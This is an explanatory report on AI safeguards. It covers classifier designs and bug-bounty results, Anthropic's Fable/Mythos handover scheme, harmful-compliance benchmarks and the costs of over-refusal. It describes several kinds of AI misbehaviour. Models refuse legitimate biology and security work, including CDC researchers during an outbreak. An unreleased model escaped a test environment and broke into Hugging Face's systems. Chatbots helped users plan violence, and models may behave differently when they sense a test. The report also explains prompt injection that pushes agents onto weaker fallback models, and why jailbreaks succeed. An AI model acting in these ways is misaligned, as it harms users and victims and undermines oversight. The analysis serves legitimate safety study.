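
| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two classifiers in sequence | Probe, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the safeguard (first design = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
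| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The drop in computation is clear, but the security ranking is less so. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. This is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, although the bounty rules and questions also changed between tests.

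Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but those figures come from different rules, thresholds and samples. When they measured the older design themselves, its rate was 0.073%, so the improvement under similar conditions is much smaller. The final system refused slightly more often than the two designs before it.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants hadn't found one for the previous design either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

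### A block or a weaker model

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents blocking safeguards as one layer of defence, alongside model alignment, monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company said this rating required stronger safeguards.

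OpenAI's earlier classifiers also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast filter first checks whether the content is about a high-harm subject such as biology, and a classifier that uses more computation runs only if it is. A student's routine biology question could therefore reach OpenAI's second stage. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

Anthropic has used its classifiers to sell one model under two names. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Any refusals trained into the weights are common to both, so the difference in what they will do comes from the safeguards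 around the model.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic usually handed flagged requests to another model instead of blocking them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and that the requests they hand over include those for malware and a large share of biology requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. The handover makes false alarms less disruptive, because legitimate users still get an answer, and it denies the stronger model's abilities to someone planning an attack.

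Anthropic can also update the classifiers without retraining the model. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply a way to exploit one. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also reported that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, and that Fable notifies users of a handover.

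### When a handover does harm

A handover assumes that the user might be dangerous, but when a model works as an agent, the threat may instead come from the files and web pages it reads for the user. An attacker can plant instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. If the planted text looks like hacking, it can trigger the classifier and pass the user's task to a weaker model that is easier to mislead. For this reason, hadad (2026) argues in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* that the system should stop and tell the user why.

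Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 support part of this objection. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the results from the company's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In a test with a strong automated attacker, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came from that model's answers, and none came from Fable's 2,826 direct answers. In another test, where the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

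These results do not show that Fable would have resisted the attacks that succeeded against its replacement. The classifier hands over the requests that look most dangerous, so Fable may have received easier ones. In a third test, handovers occurred in 23% of runs, yet Fable 5.1 was still the most robust model Anthropic had measured.

Anthropic had acknowledged a related problem in the system card almost three months before hadad's post. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with handovers was "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The classifier correctly flagged these requests as needing caution, but the handover then kept Mythos, the stronger model, from refusing them.

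A plain block would prevent both problems, since planted text could interrupt an agent's work but could not hand it to a weaker model. But it would also interrupt every harmless task that the classifier flagged by mistake, including the non-security tasks that made Fable 5.1 score lower than Mythos 5.1 on benchmarks.

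## How much harmful output do current models still produce when asked?

Current models still comply with some plainly harmful requests, and the rate varies widely by model and type of request. In a December 2026 test, 15 open-weight models complied in about 15% of runs. In a study a year earlier, ten consumer chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time when users had hinted at violent plans.

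Both figures are for people who ask plainly or with little disguise. People who try harder do not always succeed more often, because developers guard some subjects more heavily than others. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

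### Open-weight models as agents

The 15% figure comes from Arena, a company that grew out of a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is best known for ranking models by users' blind votes. Its first safety ranking for agents covers models that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations between users and AI and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy.

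Each model attempted each request five times, for about 55,000 runs in total. The runs took place in a sandbox with no internet connection and no access to real accounts, and other models judged whether the tested model had helped in each run. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, in 3.6% of runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

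On average, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. That is nearly double the rate for a single try, but much lower than the 56% (1 − 0.85^5) expected if every try succeeded independently 15% of the time. Averaging over very different models explains some of the gap but not most of it, since even the most uneven spread of rates that fits the published figures would give about 45%. The gap also appears within a single model: M3.1 Flash's single-try rate of 44.2% would become 95% over five independent tries, but the actual figure was 68.3%.

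Failures to refuse cluster on certain requests. About 71% of requests never worked, but when a request worked at all on a given model, it worked in an average of 2.6 of the five runs. Someone who repeats the same harmful request will therefore often either get help within a few tries or keep getting refusals. This clustering may make the problem easier to fix, since developers could focus further training on the kinds of request that work most often.

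Models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9%) than with those involving cyberattacks (11.6%). This may be because a fraudulent message can look much like an ordinary sales email, while fewer legitimate activities resemble an attack on a computer network.

Models complied far more often in runs that began with a tool call (26.9%) than in runs that began with text (2.1%). Together with the 15% average, these rates imply that about half of all runs began with a tool call. This difference doesn't show that making a model write first would make it safer, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to call a tool. But in 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before it refused, so a grader who read only the closing message would miss what the model had already done.

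Arena describes the ranking as a preview. Nobody followed up on a refusal or helped a model that got stuck, as a real user might, and scams attempted in the offline sandbox had no victims. The results show what the models attempted, not how much damage they could have caused. They also cover only open-weight models, though Arena plans to test proprietary ones, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same way.

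RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark, provides some evidence on how proprietary models behave when they can act. It tested three AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, as they controlled real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the remaining 280 trials produced two refusals. The 278 trials without an explicit refusal did not all end in harm, since a robot can fail at a task without refusing it. Still, the result suggests that refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to physical actions.

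### Ordinary questions after a violent hint

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, tested consumer chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

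Each scenario used four prompts. Two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a gun. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice, for 720 responses in total, or 72 per chatbot.

Perplexity gave practical help in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports 61% for ChatGPT. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, with Claude refusing in 49 of 72 cases (68%). Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

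CCDH also found that Claude tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of 12% for all ten chatbots. Claude refused less often than that, so a few of its responses must have discouraged violence without refusing the request.

Most of the requests would be ordinary on their own. A new pupil might ask for a map of the school, and a cook might ask where to buy knives in Dublin. When Claude refused to say where to buy knives, it cited the user's earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school. A chatbot that judged each message separately could fail nearly all of CCDH's scenarios and still refuse most of Arena's requests. The 75% and 15% figures therefore don't show that models became five times safer in a year, or that proprietary products are more dangerous than open-weight models.

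The gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to be due to chance, even in this small sample, but smaller differences are less certain. With 72 responses, a rate of 61% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and probably more because several responses came from each scenario. The study also had no matching set of harmless conversations, so it can't show whether the more cautious products would also refuse to help a student writing about school shootings.

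The ranking is also a year old. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

### A score for refusing and helping

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which tests models on both harmful and harmless requests. The benchmarking company launched the index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. It combines adapted versions of four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

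The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These include offensive hacking, self-harm, threats to children's safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer the mostly ordinary questions in CCDH's scenarios.

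For *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the adapted tests, experts wrote harmful prompts about national security and public safety and paired each with a harmless one. They also wrote four to seven specific questions for each harmful prompt, which a grader answers to decide how dangerous a response is. This should be more reliable than asking a grader whether a response seems harmful.

Results for older models show why the harmless prompts matter. The table uses figures from Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

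| Model | Risk from harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks safest if one reads only the risk column, but o1 was only slightly riskier and refused far fewer harmless requests.

The Safety Index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A single score is useful for choosing a product but can hide how much harmful output a model produces. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 65% of harmless ones would score 85. A model that refused 80% and answered 95% would also score 85, even though it failed to refuse harmful requests four times as often.

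The refusal rate is the better guide to how much harmful output models produce, and Artificial Analysis plots it separately. But a response that is not a refusal may still contain nothing useful.

### Why the results rarely belong to one safeguard

These figures describe whole products or whole models, so they do not measure the effect of RLHF alone. For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out what a motivated user could get from each. But a proprietary model's result can include the effects of training, hidden instructions and classifiers, while an open-weight model's result depends much more on its weights. If two models had identical training, the one behind a classifier could still score higher.

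Even without the classifiers, a model's behavior depends not only on RLHF but also on which texts its developer left out of the training data and which example answers it was trained to imitate. Any of these could explain why models rank differently in Arena.

CCDH's results are harder still to trace to a cause. Gizmodo calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning a product built on OpenAI's technology, yet My AI refused most requests while ChatGPT helped with most of them. If the underlying models were similar, the difference must come from something outside the model, such as Snapchat's instructions to it or an additional filter. In one Character.AI conversation, the chatbot recommended specific weapons, and the user then saw a notice that a filter had been triggered. The model's training had failed to prevent the answer and the filter had acted too late, but a count of harmful responses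 combines these two failures into one.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two evaluations that use the same 400 harmful requests but different testing methods and graders. The original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests and judged the responses with a classifier built on Llama 2. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a project to standardise safety tests, gives models the requests directly and uses a different classifier. A model could therefore do well in one evaluation and badly in the other with the same safeguards.

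The Safety Index also draws on OR-Bench. The version described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page identifies refusals by looking for stock phrases. A similar keyword check greatly overstated attack success in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. AIMS Lab also lists HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, meaning that so many models now do well on them that the scores no longer distinguish the best models.

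The choice of harms to test can affect safety scores more than the choice of model, and changing the mix could make the same model look safe or unsafe. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, a gap of 34 percentage points. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, a gap about twice as large.

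Models may also recognise that they are being tested. If a model has learned to be more careful during tests, the results will understate how much harmful output ordinary users get. They could also overstate it, if the model treats an obvious test as harmless and complies. Arena took its requests from real conversations, so the wording should do little to suggest a test, but a sandbox in which no website loads might. CCDH used the public products through ordinary accounts, which probably gave fewer clues.

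### Comparisons that do isolate a safeguard

To measure the effect of one safeguard, a tester has to run the same model with and without it, keeping the requests, number of tries and grader the same. Anthropic's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its improved classifiers came close to this, but it used automated jailbreaks, which are much more elaborate than plain requests.

Comparing Fable and Mythos is another way to measure the effect of outer safeguards, because the two have the same weights but different safeguards around them. The tester would give both the same harmful requests and count answers from Fable's fallback models separately. Testers can also record whether the detector blocked a request or the model itself refused it, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* did. This is less informative than switching the detector off, because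 it doesn't show how the model would have answered the requests that the detector blocked.

The clearest evidence on training is OpenAI's controlled comparison of safe-completions with refusal training. But both models had safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how often the model would have given harmful answers without any. Anthropic compared a model trained only to be helpful with one also trained to be harmless, but it used prompts that people had written to defeat its classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how the models respond to plain requests. Measuring RLHF's effect on those responses would require testing a current model before and after that stage of training, and companies have good reason not to release the earlier version.

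The effect of constrained decoding is easier to isolate because the method doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers can run the same open-weight model with and without a rule or a safety score, as in the steering experiments on small models. Neither Arena's ranking nor the CCDH study makes such a comparison, so their rates of harmful output are not evidence that constrained decoding works or fails.

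## What do the safeguards cost people with legitimate requests?

For legitimate users, the main drawbacks of safeguards are that models refuse harmless requests, do worse on permitted tasks, take more time and computing, and treat some groups of users worse than others. Refusals of harmless requests are now rare on average, but they mostly affect people who work on sensitive subjects such as computer security and biology.

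### Counting refusals of harmless requests

In 2023, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced XSTest, one of the first tests of over-refusal. They wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, including figures of speech and questions about historical events, and added 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. Full refusals fell to 14% when the researchers removed the hidden instructions that Meta recommended, so much of the over-refusal came from those instructions rather than from training.

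A test of a few hundred handwritten prompts soon becomes too easy, so OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. A language model produced harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and a panel of other models removed any that remained harmful. This gave 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The later study of 72 models as robotic health attendants found no such correlation, so the trade-off does not always hold. Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, so a 20% refusal rate on that set does not mean that a model refuses 20% of everyday requests.

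Current models do very well on some tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on harmful requests and on harmless but sensitive ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its API, once without a system prompt and once with the Claude.ai system prompt.

| | Harmful responses, no instructions | Harmful responses, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
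|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they prevented about 486 harmful responses per 10,000 harmful requests and caused 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Harmless requests are far more common, and when there are more than about 14 for every harmful one, needless refusals outnumber prevented harmful responses. Whether the instructions are still worthwhile then depends on how bad the harm is.

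Anthropic wrote and graded this test itself, and a score of 0% suggests the harmless prompts were fairly easy. It also ran the test without the classifiers that check requests to Fable in ordinary use. A similar classifier caused most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, so the table probably leaves out much of what Fable's users experience.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Per million requests, it flags an average of 9.5 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of flagged requests are harmless.

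| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 34% |

The numbers are invented, although 0.05% is about the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused in its published tests. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the classifier caught all 10 harmful requests, 98% of flags would still fall on harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 53 times lower, or roughly one in 105,000. A bound on needless interventions, like the one for value-filtered decoding, can limit how many harmless answers a safeguard disturbs, but it doesn't change how rare harmful requests are.

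Banning users after one flag is a bad idea, since nearly all of them would be innocent. Waiting for several flags helps less than one might expect, because false alarms are not spread evenly. If a classifier raises 500 false alarms in a million requests, and all of them fall on the 10,000 requests about biology, the false-alarm rate for biology is 5%, a hundred times the average. A toxicologist could trigger the classifier several times a week while doing nothing wrong.

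### What Fable loses compared with Mythos

The Fable and Mythos models differ only in their outer safeguards, so comparing their scores shows how much those safeguards reduce performance on permitted work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives both models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The system card confirms these scores and gives rounded ones for the previous pair. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two models on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research.

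| | Fable | Mythos | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 45% | 3 |
| Version 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |
| Version 5.2, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 |

The 5.1-point gap is about 8% of Mythos's score. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, giving standard errors of about 1.9 and 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

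In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the benchmark with older classifiers than the ones it was launching. If so, 5.1 points may overstate what customers lost from September onwards.

paddo claims that these tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, but Anthropic's documents don't fully confirm this. According to the system card, the benchmark emphasises work such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. None of that is hacking, but the card doesn't list every kind of task or identify the ones that set off the classifier. Most of the interventions were probably false alarms, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these figures whether all of them were.

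Because the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually takes over flagged cyber requests, the cost depends on two things:

gap = share of attempts handed over × (Mythos's success rate on them − the replacement's success rate)

If the classifier handed over 15% of attempts, for example, and the success rate on those fell from 60% to 26%, the gap would be 5.1 points. By the same formula, if the measured gap is accurate, safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of attempts, because a handover can at most turn a certain success into a certain failure. The same false-alarm rate also produces a larger gap as the main model improves, unless the replacement improves too.

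Anthropic likewise attributes the version 5.2 gap to tasks where safeguards intervened. The gaps of 5.1 and 0.7 points do not establish that the cost fell between versions. The benchmarks are different, and for version 5.1 the standard error on Terminal-Bench-Science was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. With errors that large, a gap of 0.7 points cannot be distinguished from zero, and chance could also hide a gap of several points.

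Safeguards also interrupt permitted work on other benchmarks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks in areas such as office work, online retail and web research. The safeguards interrupted 15 of 324 attempts (4.6%). In 11 of these, a fallback model completed some or all of the task. The classifiers ended the other four, which counted as failures. The effect on the score was probably small. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, and would have scored 79.0% if it had succeeded in the four attempts that the classifiers ended.

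Long tasks are much more likely to be interrupted. In tests on ProgramBench, where teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and its documentation, a fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of runs, although it took fewer than 1% of turns overall. Working backwards from a compiled program resembles what some attackers do, which may explain some of these interruptions. But false alarms add up over any long task. If a classifier wrongly fires on 0.5% of turns at random, a 250-turn task has about a 71% chance of at least one interruption.

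The effect of a block also depends on the user's software, because users lose the whole task if their program can't continue but may lose very little if it has a working fallback. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, another model finished the work.

Comparing Fable with Mythos is the right way to measure what the safeguards do, but most users didn't have that choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that if the company hadn't used broad classifiers, it would have held back Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards scored higher than Opus 5, at 52.3%. For general technical work, Fable with occasional interruptions was better than the other models Anthropic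 sold.

### Reasoning lost in training

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of safety training by testing open models before and after it. Comparing Fable with Mythos cannot reveal these drawbacks, because both models have had the same safety training.

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) called a "safety tax". They took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of harmful requests and fine-tuned it on short refusals. Harmful answers fell to under 1%, but average accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions dropped by about 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model instead on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples include long reasoning, lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to about 30% of harmful requests.

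One explanation is that the short refusals taught the model to stop reasoning early. It had learned to solve problems by writing out many steps, and the new examples trained it to answer after almost none. If that is right, the loss comes from how short the examples were rather than from making the model safer.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on 1,000 selected examples in which a model reasons through a safety policy before it answers. This improved safety scores by an average of 40% on four tests and reduced reasoning ability by an average of only 1.1%. Safety training can therefore weaken reasoning, but better data largely avoids the loss, at least for open models of this size. It is hard to know whether leading commercial models still lose some reasoning ability this way, because their developers don't release versions from before safety training.

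Some steering methods have a similar effect without changing any weights. SafeDecoding, for example, made models worse at school mathematics, which would affect users even when their requests were harmless.

### Delay, and limits that users cannot see

The computing cost of classifiers has fallen sharply, and the longer delays now come from the work people have to do after a refusal.

Refusals affect security teams most during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay for Cisco's Talos security blog, describes models that refuse to decode disguised malware or explain how a working exploit operates, so analysts have to do the work by hand. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching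 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

Hugging Face could switch because running open-weight models is its business, but Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't do the same during a crisis. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a replacement ready. He also argues that attackers don't have this problem, because they can choose models with fewer restrictions.

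The incident shows that a refusal can delay urgent defensive work, but Bianco gives no refusal rates to show how often this happens. He identifies the model only as Hugging Face's primary cloud model, so it is unclear whether its training or a separate detector caused the refusal. His claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning is doubtful as a general rule. A team that needs the strongest available model to understand a new attack may still be better off with a restricted model that helps most of the time.

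Users who receive a refusal at least know to look elsewhere. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, and at first it didn't show users when the limits applied. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of their traffic. They are probably much heavier users than average, so the true share would be lower, but the example shows that an overall rate can be a poor guide to the effect on the people most affected.

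Anthropic reversed the policy. It said it would visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. This visibility matters especially for research, because someone who unknowingly receives deliberately weakened help may attribute poor results to the idea they were testing.

### Biologists and public-health researchers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which it knew would frustrate legitimate users. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. This is a serious complaint, but too little is known to measure the harm. The article devotes one sentence to it and does not say how many requests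 Claude blocked or whether the delay affected anyone's health.

Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that beneficial and dangerous biology often look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. People planning to make a weapon can describe their work as research of this kind, and the company judged that Fable 5 could give them help they couldn't find elsewhere.

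It therefore sets the classifier's boundary to block some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In August 2026 it moved that boundary by rewriting the rules that define harmless biology in more detail, asking experts to comment on the changes, and retraining the classifier on new data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model as a result.

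The new classifier mainly benefits doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the first classifier wrongly stopped 1,000 requests a day, the new one would still wrongly stop 150, and a larger share of those would probably come from scientists.

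Anthropic made a similar change for cybersecurity, and says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a change of policy rather than better detection, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It is not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source code, though a company checking software it has bought may lack it too.

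Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's classifiers remain more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because a more capable model justifies a wider safety margin. People who use the best model for defensive coding therefore face more interruptions than they would with Opus 5. OpenAI's safe-completions reduce the problem by letting a model give general help where it would once have refused.

### Dialects and assumed identities

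Some burdens depend on who the user is or appears to be. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used several methods to reduce GPT-2's toxic output. They found that the model's ability to predict text declined more for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups than for white-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened the gap.

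The cause was the training data, which consisted of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They applied the toxic label more often to comments in African American English or with words such as "gay", even when the comments were harmless, so the safeguards learned to avoid the dialect along with the insults. DExperts, which steers a model away from toxic text, also learned from labelled online comments and could have the same flaw.

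Later work suggests that training on human preferences can hide this kind of bias without removing it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models matching texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. Models trained with human feedback said favourable things about Black people when asked directly. But they still assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes.

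That study did not count refusals, but Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) did in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users, followed by the same requests for censored or illegal information. It refused more often when the user seemed to be younger, female or Asian American. All of these experiments used older models, and the rates may be very different today. Anthropic's over-refusal test covers seven languages, from Arabic to Russian, but comparing languages would not show whether a model treats two dialects of English differently.

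### Vetted access

Laboratories mainly accommodate professionals who work in the blocked areas by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the cybersecurity programme already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, and that access to Mythos would follow.

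The delay before Mythos arrived hampered some kinds of work. In September 2026, the system card recommended Opus 5, with vetted access, for security work that Fable would not do. One of the card's tests measured how often models could turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, which security teams sometimes do to show that a flaw is serious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 offered no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests.

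By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 itself, through two programmes that Anthropic says it had recently expanded. This is a better solution than loosening the classifier for everyone, because whether an answer is safe can depend on who is asking.

Vetting also causes problems for legitimate users, however. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, which may be a problem for a hospital or a company with confidential research, although some customers can avoid this. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The programmes also suit people with an established employer better than independent researchers or students, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. And vetting does little for an outbreak team unless someone has approved the team before the outbreak starts.

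## Why does a determined user get past them?

Trained refusals fail against determined users mainly because safety training competes with the rest of a model's training and covers only part of what the model can do. Classifiers and other checks on text can miss harm that depends on facts outside the text.

### Why trained refusals give way

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations that are still the usual starting point. It calls the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals usually agree. But a user can word a harmful request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. The model's training to follow instructions or predict text then favours complying.

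RLHF's objective contains a conflict, because it rewards the model for responses people prefer but applies a KL penalty when the model moves away from its behaviour before RLHF. InstructGPT's training also penalised the model for becoming worse at predicting ordinary text. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that larger models and more data won't remove the conflict, and that developers may need to include human values from the first stage of training.

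The second explanation is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns from a huge range of languages, formats and styles, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. The model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it, because nothing in its safety training looked like that.

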